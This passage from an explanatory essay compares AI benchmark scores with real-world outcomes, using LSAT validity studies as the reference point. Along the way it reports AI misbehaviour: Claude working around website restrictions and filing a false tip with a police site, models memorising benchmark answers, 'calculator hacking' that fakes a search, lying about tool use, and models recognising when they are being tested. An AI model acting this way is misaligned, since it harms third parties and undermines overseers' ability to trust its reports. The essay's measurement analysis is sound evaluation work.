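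The experiment was too small to rule out a modest fall in the coached group's correlation, since it had only a 57 percent chance of detecting a change of 0.10. Students had also taken some of the school-leaving exams before the coaching, so the results are weaker evidence about how well the test predicts later performance.

### How developers can raise a score

A developer may train a model on a benchmark's questions and answers, sometimes by accident, because the training data includes web pages with copies of them. Researchers call this contamination. It is like an applicant seeing the exam in advance, which LSAC works hard to prevent. The developer can also train the model on new tasks that resemble the benchmark's. Like an LSAT course, this may teach a general skill or only how to handle one type of question.

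Developers can also make many versions of a model and publish only the best result. Suppose each of 20 versions would answer 70 percent of a large pool of questions correctly, and the developer tests them all on a 500-question benchmark. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of 20 independent results averages 1.87 standard errors above the true value, so the winning version would score about 73.8 percent, although it is no better than the others and would tend to score about 70 percent on new questions.

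Law schools do something similar when they use an applicant's highest score. WTOP's *How Law Schools Look at Applicants With Multiple LSAT Scores* (2020) explains that schools generally averaged the scores until reporting rules changed in 2006, then switched to the highest. Average scores predict first-year grades slightly better than highest scores do.

Finally, developers can change the software around the model, which controls what tools it can use and how long it can work. In February 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI upgraded this software for a programming benchmark, along with the test environments and the limits on how much text the models could use. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that performance improved significantly. The new scores may better measure what the models can do, but a firm that runs the same models in simpler software may not get the same results.

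### What tuning does to a correlation

A simple model shows when these methods matter. Here "tuning" means whatever raises a system's benchmark score apart from general ability and luck:

score = ability + tuning + noise

outcome = ability + other causes

Suppose that ability has a variance of 1 across a group of systems, noise has a variance of 0.25 and other causes have a variance of 1, and that all of these are independent. Without tuning, ability is the only thing that the score and the outcome share, so their covariance is 1:

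*r* = 1 / √(1.25 × 2) ≈ 0.63

If developers tune their systems to different degrees, and this has nothing to do with ability, tuning acts as extra noise. With a variance of 1 for tuning, the correlation falls:

*r* = 1 / √(2.25 × 2) ≈ 0.47

The explained variance drops from 40 to 22 percent. If tuning instead adds exactly one unit to every system's score, the differences between systems don't change, and neither does the correlation. But a buyer who still used the relationship from before tuning would forecast 0.8 units too much for every system, because the best forecast of the outcome without tuning is 1/1.25, or 0.8, times the score.

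Training towards a benchmark may also improve the outcome. If tuning varies between systems and half of its effect carries over, the correlation is slightly higher than with no tuning at all:

*r* = 1.5 / √(2.25 × 2.25) ≈ 0.67

The next table compares the four cases. Scores and outcomes are differences from the average of the untuned systems, and tuning averages zero in the last two rows.

| Tuning | Correlation | Explained variance | Expected outcome for a system that scores 2 |
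|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 40% | 1.60 |
| One unit for every system | 0.63 | 40% | 0.80 |
| Varies, and none carries over | 0.47 | 22% | 0.89 |
| Varies, and half carries over | 0.67 | 44% | 1.33 |

Tuning therefore makes forecasts of a system's performance less accurate whenever it raises scores more than outcomes, even if the excess is the same for every system. It makes rankings less accurate when the excess differs between systems, unless the strongest systems also gain the most. If outcomes rise as much as scores, tuning harms neither. Real tuning rarely lowers a score, so uneven tuning usually harms both.

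The model also explains why coaching has done little harm to admission tests. Suppose a quarter of candidates take a course that adds a quarter of a standard deviation to their scores and teaches them nothing useful. If scores have a variance of 1 without coaching, coaching increases it by 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.25², or about 0.012, and the correlation falls by about 0.6 percent of its value.

*Effects of Coaching on the Validity of the SAT* (Baydar, 1990) reached a similar result using a more detailed simulation in which coaching taught only tricks specific to the test. Growth in coaching over ten years probably lowered the SAT's correlation with first-year college grades by no more than 1 percent.

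AI benchmarks are more vulnerable to uneven preparation than the LSAT is. One model may have been trained on many of the answers while another has been trained on none, a much bigger difference than a few weeks of coaching makes. The leading models are also close together in ability. If ability has a variance of only 0.25 among shortlisted products, the same uneven tuning cuts the explained variance from 10 percent to about 3 percent.

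### Memorised answers

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark for which Epoch AI upgraded its software, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model can't see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, and many developers used it to announce progress. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised others to do the same.

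OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of the company's models did not solve consistently. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of the problems. In one case, the tests required a specific function name that the problem description didn't mention. A programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail, but a model could pass by remembering the original fix.

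OpenAI audited problems that its model often failed, so the 59.4 percent is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. It corresponds to about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 percent, although the 362 that OpenAI did not audit may also contain flaws. A model that solved everything except the 82 flawed problems would score about 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent, which left little room for honest improvement, and a higher score could easily have come from knowing details that the descriptions left out.

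OpenAI also looked for memorised answers by having GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns on each problem. Each model reproduced parts of the original fix or the problem's text in some cases, and Google's model did so when given only the problem's ID.

This is convincing evidence of contamination, but OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points contamination added to each model's score. If it helped all three models equally, their ranking could still be right. OpenAI's conclusion that higher scores "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real programming therefore goes further than its evidence. The evidence does support no longer using the benchmark to compare leading models, particularly since passing the tests doesn't mean a project's maintainers would accept the code.

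Knowledge from training can also be useful. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it mentioned a feature from a later version of Django, a popular toolkit for building websites. Knowing Django's history gave the model an unfair advantage on the test, but the same knowledge could help someone who works with Django.

Researchers can look for memorisation by changing the wording of questions. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans*, had GPT-4o rewrite 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, and gave both versions to six older models. When the rewrite referred to a question's main subjects only indirectly, average accuracy fell from 61.5 to 54.5 percent. The two best models each lost 14.6 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.6. The rewording changed the models'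 scores and the gaps between them, but all six stayed in the same order.

These results are weak evidence of contamination, because indirect wording can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen it. GPT-4o wrote the new versions, which may have made them easier for it. DeepSeek-R1 got only 29 percent of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four choices, which suggests a problem with how the researchers ran or scored that model.

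Tests written after training ends avoid many of these difficulties. In Ku's study, GPT-5 missed a smaller share of questions on the new LSAT than on the older ones. If its high score had depended on remembering published answers, it should have done worse on the new exam.

### A competition with hidden tasks

Hidden tasks can show how much of a score carries over to unfamiliar work. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines a competition to build AI agents for industrial maintenance, such as diagnosing faults in cooling equipment. It attracted 149 teams, but only about two dozen scored above zero. Every entry used the same language model, Llama 3 70B, so teams could compete only by changing the software and instructions around it. They changed how the system divided a job into steps in the planning track,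 and how it carried out those steps in the execution track.

Teams could see their scores on 11 public tasks and revise their entries, with up to 50 attempts. The organisers then ran each team's best public entry in each track on 11 hidden tasks involving types of equipment that hadn't appeared before.

| Result | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | 20 | 13 |
| Mean public score | 54.0 | 54.6 |
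| Mean hidden score | 42.7 | 53.2 |
| Rank correlation between public and hidden scores | 0.69 | −0.13 |

In planning, scores fell by an average of 11.3 points from the public tasks to the hidden ones, but the teams' ranking stayed partly the same. In execution, the average score barely changed, but the public ranking didn't help predict the hidden one. The public leader fell from 8 out of 11 tasks to 5, while two other teams rose from 5 to 7.

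Thirteen teams are too few for a firm conclusion about execution. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) gives a 95 percent interval of about −0.64 to 0.45 for the correlation and calls the result "suggestive only". Each team's score is also imprecise because there were only eleven tasks. If a team would succeed on 54 percent of such tasks in the long run, luck alone would give its score a standard deviation of √(0.54 × 0.46 / 11), or 15 percentage points. The teams all used the same model, so they may have been about equally good. In that case, the correlation would be close to zero even if no team had tuned its entry to the public tasks.

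Tuning may not explain the fall in planning scores either. One entry equivalent to the organisers' starting template scored 72.7 percent on the public tasks and 54.5 percent on the hidden ones. It lost 18 points without any visible tuning, which suggests the hidden tasks were harder. Choosing each team's best public entry would also have made some decline likely, as in the example of the 20 model versions. To separate these causes, organisers could run several unmodified entries on both sets of tasks and subtract their average fall from everyone else's.

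The official ranking's formula also gave public scores twice the weight of hidden ones, which rewarded tuning. One component had almost no effect because it ranged from 0 to 1 while the others ranged from 0 to 100. When Patel, Shyalika and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights and scales, the official winner came first in only 44 percent.

Even a high correlation between public and hidden scores would show only that the ranking didn't depend on the particular tasks teams had seen. It would not show how well the agents would work in a factory, because both sets of tasks belong to the same benchmark.

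### Training on cases like the test

New questions of the same type can expose memorised answers, but a model may do well on them and still handle little else. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this problem with a test that put older Claude models in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour.

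Other training carried over better. Training a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents describing how Claude should act and why.

A low rate of misbehaviour on the test could therefore mean that the model has become less likely to misbehave in general, or only in situations like those in its training. A buyer who sees only the score can't tell which, and testing the model on new but similar dilemmas might not help. The buyer would need a test quite different from the developer's training cases. The experiments cover only one company's older models and one kind of behaviour, so they don't show how often narrow training misleads buyers in general.

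### New test sets and equal training

Even after years of competition on the same benchmark, models can rank in much the same order on a new test. During the 2010s, researchers repeatedly tested image-recognition models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models stayed in largely the same order. Improvements on the old photographs went with even larger improvements on the new ones.

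If researchers had mainly been fitting their models to the old photographs, later gains should have shrunk on the new set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* cites their work as evidence that rankings do not hold on new data, but one of their main findings was that the order of the models stayed stable. The models varied widely in accuracy, though, so their order was easier to preserve than that of a few close competitors. They also came before today's language models, whose training data is far more likely to include the test itself.

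Researchers can also deal with uneven tuning by giving every model the same training. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) applied this method to 61 language models and 24 benchmarks. Before each benchmark test, the researchers trained every model on the same examples for that benchmark. The rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much more closely than they did for the models as released. In the simple model above, replacing uneven tuning with equal tuning would raise the correlation with the outcome from 0.47 back to 0.63, but the experiment measured only agreement between benchmarks, not outcomes from real use.

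Equal training is most useful to a firm that plans to train a model on its own data, because it shows which models respond best to training. A firm that buys a finished product gets whatever tuning the developer has already done. It usually can't retrain the product or inspect the training data, but it can test the product on tasks from its own work that the developer has never seen.

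## Trials with users and records of deployed systems

A firm that tests an AI product on its own past work still leaves out the users, who decide what to ask, how much to tell the system and whether to follow its advice. Trials with users include those decisions, so their results are closer than benchmark scores to the outcome a buyer cares about. They also show that a system can fall short for reasons unrelated to what its test measured, such as a patient leaving out a symptom or an alert appearing after the doctor has already explained the treatment.

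### Medical advice for patients and for clinicians

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) at the University of Oxford tested whether AI models help members of the public judge medical problems. They gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations from a set of ten, and asked what condition might be responsible and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. They randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the control group used any source they liked.

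When the researchers gave the same situations directly to the models, the models on average named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2 percent, which was no better than the control group.

The models could identify the conditions, so most of that gap arose in the conversations. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always recognise the right answer among a model's suggestions. Scores on exam questions from MedQA, a standard medical benchmark, didn't predict these failures. Neither did conversations in which another AI model played the patient, so a developer that replaced human testers with simulated ones would have missed the problem. The participants weren't ill, and someone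 with real symptoms might describe them more fully. Newer models may also ask better questions.

GPT-4o was more useful in a group of Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the clinics' AI Consult tool, which used GPT-4o to check each patient's record as the clinician filled it in. A green mark meant no concerns, a yellow bell meant moderate ones, and a red pop-up meant a safety problem that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

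The study covered 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, some with the tool and some without. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Korom and colleagues also report that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits, which is 5.5 errors per 100 visits. If that was a 16 percent reduction, the original rate was:

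0.055 / 0.16 ≈ 0.34

Diagnostic errors therefore fell from about 34 to 29 per 100 visits. By the same calculation, treatment errors fell from about 55 to 48.

In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the other patients, a difference that could be due to chance. Since nearly everyone recovered, a real improvement would have been hard to detect. The physicians judged care from written records, so the fall in errors may partly reflect better notes instead of better care. Staff from Penda and OpenAI took part in the study, which is another reason to replicate it.

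When GPT-4.1 rather than physicians graded the visits, the measured reductions were larger, at 19 percent for diagnostic errors and 22 percent for treatment errors. If the physicians were right, a clinic that relied on an AI grader would have overestimated the tool's benefit.

Penda got these results after changing when the tool gave feedback. With an earlier version, clinicians had to press a button to get feedback. They used it in only about 60 percent of visits and often ignored correct advice. Penda then tried running the check when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the next steps and was reluctant to take them back. The final version ran whenever the clinician finished a section of the record. Penda also chose speed over the extra accuracy of slower reasoning models, because late advice was no use. The effect grew after managers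 began encouraging clinicians to use the tool.

GPT-4o would have had the same MedQA score in the Oxford and Nairobi studies, which show that the same benchmark score can go with no benefit in one setting and a substantial benefit in another. The studies can't isolate the effect of the interface because their users, tasks and comparison groups differed.

### Developers working with AI tools

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers in early 2025. According to the trial's summary, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR randomly decided whether developers could use AI. When they could use AI, they mainly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

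The developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent), but they believed it had made them faster. In a later study of code review, METR (2026) points out that the best models at the time of the trial could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified without help.

These results don't contradict each other. Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. With AI, the developer spends 40 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, which is good enough half the time. In the other half, the developer starts again and spends another hour. The average is:

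40 + 0.5 × 60 = 70 minutes

The AI solves half of the tasks, but the developer takes 17 percent longer. A benchmark score measures how often the AI succeeds but not how much time the user loses when it fails.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced the time per task by 18 percent for the returning developers and 4 percent for the new ones. Both confidence intervals extend to a 9 percent slowdown. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent analysis of the same data, puts the speedup at 6 percent overall and 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

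These figures are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 15 percent. If the developer holds back 20 of the 30, the trial includes 80 tasks, of which AI shortens 10, and the measured saving is 6.25 percent.

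LSAC can correct for selection because it has the rejected applicants' LSAT scores, but METR has no comparable record of the tasks that developers held back. METR had also cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more of them from taking part. Some developers ran several AI agents at once, so they couldn't easily say how long any one task had taken.

METR (2026) concludes in its February progress report that newer models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much. The 2025 slowdown is therefore evidence about the tools of that time, but little evidence about current ones. SWE-bench scores also rose over the same period, so better scores accompanied real gains in this case, although two points in time can't establish how closely scores and gains are related.

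### Whether maintainers would accept the code

A bug fix can pass every test and still be unwelcome to a project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept and have to work with the code afterwards. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five AI models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

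Reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests. In some cases the code was untidy or didn't follow the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. In others, the change broke something else or didn't properly fix the bug, which the tests were meant to catch.

The maintainers' decisions were noisy too. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and the maintainers approved only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34 percent became 50 percent. On average, benchmark scores were 35 percentage points higher than approval rates before this adjustment and 24 points higher after it.

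The gap between test scores and maintainer approval also differed between models, so it could change their ranking. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers approved hardly any more of its changes, because most of the additional changes that passed had poor code quality. GPT-5 was also substantially weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Five models are too few to show how closely a ranking by approval would match the ranking by test scores.

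METR doesn't treat the rejections as evidence of a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally get comments and revise the change. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. Part of the gap may come from how people set the models up and work with them.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 issues and found one where the tests had rejected a valid change. The assumption may be too harsh on stronger models, which fail mainly on the harder problems. OpenAI says project tests can be too strict because developers write them to check one particular fix, not every acceptable one.

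FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to include maintainers' judgement in the score. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. They also listed "blockers", the requirements a change must meet before they would accept it, and other qualities they would like to see. A change scores zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise gets credit for the other qualities it has.

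In one task, the model must write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the remaining lines. The program prints the same text either way, so an ordinary test would pass it. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, the message would be split between two places. The maintainer had classed this as a fault that must be fixed before the code is accepted.

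A FrontierCode score is the share of tasks on which a model passes the blockers, multiplied by its average credit on those tasks, so it is not the share of changes that a maintainer would accept. A model that passes the blockers on 60 of 100 tasks and averages 80 percent credit on those scores 48. Lu and colleagues report each model's score at the reasoning setting where it did best, so a firm that chooses a cheaper setting should expect a lower score.

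In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 34.3 percent on FrontierCode's 100 hardest tasks and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 gives zero to runs in which the model unfairly looked up a solution online. Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026, and in November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1 percent on it, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. Changes to the benchmark could account for part of the difference between 34.3 and 49.1 percent, so that difference doesn't measure progress since June.

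FrontierCode should predict whether maintainers would accept a change better than tests alone do, but it still relies on rubrics and AI graders instead of maintainers' own judgments. Cognition could check the benchmark by showing maintainers a new set of changes and measuring how often their decisions match its results, as METR did for SWE-bench Verified.

Some informal evidence suggests that scores on Cognition's benchmark track usefulness. In Anthropic's customer story *Working at the frontier*, Cognition's Silas Alberti recalls that Claude Fable 5 scored about 30 percent on the hardest tasks, when the previous Opus model had scored about 10. He says the engineers first suspected a bug, then found that the model was better in their own work. However, Anthropic published the story to promote its model, Cognition built the benchmark, and the story includes no measurement of the improvement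 in the engineers' work. Alberti also remarks that engineers usually argue for weeks about whether a higher score means a better model, which may be more informative.

### Collections of cases

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, present 28 cases from education, health care, software and law in which a system did well on some measure but fell short in practice. They conclude that the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is systematic. Mixed results like those above are easy to miss in a list of failures.

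The cases can't show how common the gap is. The table's heading describes them as documented cases of divergence, so the table excludes systems that scored well and also worked well. The 28 failures might come from 30 deployments or from 30,000. Someone could make an equally long list of lawyers with high LSAT scores who lost their licences, and it wouldn't show that the LSAT predicts nothing. To get a rate, a researcher would have to choose deployments before knowing how they turned out, for example by taking every AI tool that a group of hospitals bought in one year.

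Some of the 28 entries aren't deployments. One combines older psychology research on memory with the suggestion that AI summaries "plausibly" weaken learning. Another covers systems that tutor students about as well as human tutors on the problems the students practised, but researchers have seldom measured the effect on other problems. Missing evidence of a benefit is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a system failed.

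The collection is more useful for identifying what can go wrong. In one case, an algorithm predicted patients' future health care costs, and health systems used it to decide who needed extra care. Less money had been spent on Black patients, so at the same risk score they had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The algorithm chose the wrong patients because its criterion was cost, and predicting cost more accurately wouldn't have fixed that.

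In another case, lawyers filed a court document that cited six judicial opinions invented by ChatGPT. The false citations reached the court because the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases existed and believed its answer, instead of looking for the cases in a legal database. A benchmark of legal knowledge might not reveal that a model invents cases or that lawyers fail to check them.

Mondal and Bhardwaj propose measuring a system's utility instead, which they define as the change in what a person can do:

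*U* = *C*(after) − *C*(before)

Here *C* stands for several measures of the person's capability, such as the quality of their decisions and how much they remember later. "Before" can mean either the person's earlier ability or their present ability without AI. The choice matters because a student who uses an AI tutor for a year will know more at the end, but most students learn something in a year anyway. Only a comparison with similar people who didn't use the system can separate its effect from ordinary learning, which is why the Oxford and METR trials had a condition without the AI under study.

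Company returns are an even more distant outcome. Perrett and colleagues cite a study of pilot programmes in which 95 percent of AI projects produced no return on investment. A project can fail to earn a return because the model makes mistakes, but also because the company chose an unimportant task, paid too much or didn't change how its staff worked. Comparing the figure with a benchmark score requires knowing which of these happened.

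### Unintended actions on real websites

Besides doing a requested task badly, a system can do something that nobody wanted. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published by Anthropic in October 2026, describes cases where Claude did this on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping.

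In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, and Anthropic called the overall impact of the incidents minimal. The police objected that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the tip. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

Claude would earn points on a web-browsing benchmark for finding the right page, filling in the form and submitting it, the same skills it used to send the false tip. Models with higher capability scores could therefore cause more incidents of this kind, or fewer if they also have better judgement. A buyer needs to test separately whether the model stops when it reaches a restriction.

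Anthropic's choices also mattered. It had connected its tests to the live internet, which let Claude reach the police website, and its monitoring didn't catch the false tip in time. As with the 28 cases, a failure rate can't be calculated from the report without a count of all the occasions when Claude could have done something similar. Most of these incidents happened before any customer was involved, so they are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour.

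### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has a way to estimate such rates before a model's release and then check the estimates against real use. This is the closest that AI developers have come to LSAC's yearly studies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) start with conversations that ChatGPT users had with an earlier model, after removing identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user message and have the new model write the next reply.

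Another AI model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing sexual content or lying about having used a tool. The share of replies with each problem is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to the new model's real conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series.

Across 60 forecasts for three of the models, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91. This would mean that the forecasts explained 83 percent of the variance, but that figure isn't comparable to the LSAT's 14 percent, because the researchers calculated the correlation on a logarithmic scale, across kinds of misbehaviour that range from very rare to fairly common. Suppose three problems occur in 1, 10 and 100 of every 100,000 replies, and a forecaster predicts 2, 5 and 200. Every forecast is wrong by a factor of two,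 but the correlation on a logarithmic scale is still 0.94. Differences between the kinds of misbehaviour affect the correlation, as differences between the two law schools did when their students were pooled.

In a more demanding test, Williams and colleagues compared the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with two simple alternatives. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other used OpenAI's existing safety tests, which consist of prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave and cover only nine of the categories. The table shows how often the new method came closer to the observed rate.

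| Change in the real rate | Closer than assuming no change | Closer than existing safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| By a factor of 1.5 or more | 8 of 11 categories | 4 of 4 |
| Less than that | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

Overall, the method was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It was more useful when rates did change, which is when a developer most needs a warning. For changes of that size across the releases studied, it predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time in categories that the existing tests also covered, compared with 54 percent for those tests. But developers don't know in advance which rates will change, so they can't use the method only for those.

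The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause, they had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies from its own real conversations. The rates still differed from those in actual use, so the test software must not have matched the real product closely enough. Without that mismatch, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

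The method also deals with a problem that the LSAT doesn't have, which is that an AI model may behave differently in use if it can tell when it's being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 percent of those from ordinary evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4 percent of real ones. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. This similarity removes one reason to doubt the forecasts, though it doesn't prove that models behave better when tested.

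One limit is that the same AI grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so the two can agree even if the grader consistently misses some kinds of misbehaviour. Law professors, by contrast, grade exams without using the LSAT. The researchers had also updated their software after GPT-5.4 came out, although they finalized the forecasts before looking at the observed rates. A sample of this kind is also likely to miss very rare failures. If a disaster happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10 percent chance of containing one.

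Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can try the method with public ones. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. For each of 18 kinds of misbehaviour, they ranked five OpenAI models by how often it occurred on WildChat and by how often it occurred in real use. The mean rank correlation between the two was 0.57.

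Of the AI figures, the 0.57 is closest in design to LSAC's mean correlation of 0.38 between students' highest LSAT scores and their first-year grades. It relates test results to an outcome in real use, across test takers, and it averages over categories as LSAC averages over schools. But LSAC has about 457 students per school, and Sheahan and Carroll had only five models per category. If there were no real relationship, a rank correlation across five models would have a standard deviation of 1/√(5 − 1), or 0.5. Averaging over 18 categories makes the result much less noisy, though every category uses the same five models, all from one company. The test was also a sample of ordinary conversations, so the 0.57 isn't evidence that scores on reasoning or coding benchmarks predict misbehaviour.

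Williams and colleagues used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and they were right 63.9 percent of the time. That is close to the accuracy of LSAT scores, which put 62 percent of pairs of students in the right order.

Sheahan and Carroll found that the WildChat forecasts were much worse for misbehaviour connected with agents, which use tools and carry out long tasks. Errors in those categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which an agent could misreport its work or lie about a tool. Such data would be a poor basis for predicting incidents like the false police tip.

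Williams and colleagues have begun to address this using records of OpenAI employees' work with coding agents. Another AI model imitates the tools, so the model being tested can't damage real systems. When the imitating model had access to the original code and past tool responses, an AI judge mistook its imitation for the real record 49.5 percent of the time, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing. Realistic tests should improve forecasting, but measuring the improvement requires comparing the forecasts with the model's later behaviour.

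A company that uses AI can apply the same idea to its own requests. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, built a benchmark for the company T-Tech by sampling from roughly 100,000 requests that its internal applications had sent to its language models in one month. When they trained a model to follow instructions better, its score on a public Russian-language benchmark rose from 92.5 to 94.9, but its score on T-Tech's benchmark fell from 66.0 to 64.3. Anyone who looked only at the public score would have thought the training had helped with the company's work.

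Even a benchmark made from real requests may need adjusting before it can forecast how well a model will do in use. Many of T-Tech's requests are nearly identical, so the researchers sampled each type in proportion to the square root of its frequency. A type with 10,000 requests gets only ten times as many places in the benchmark as one with 100, although it is a hundred times as common. Rare tasks are better represented as a result, but the company would have to restore the original proportions to estimate how often the model will succeed in a normal month.
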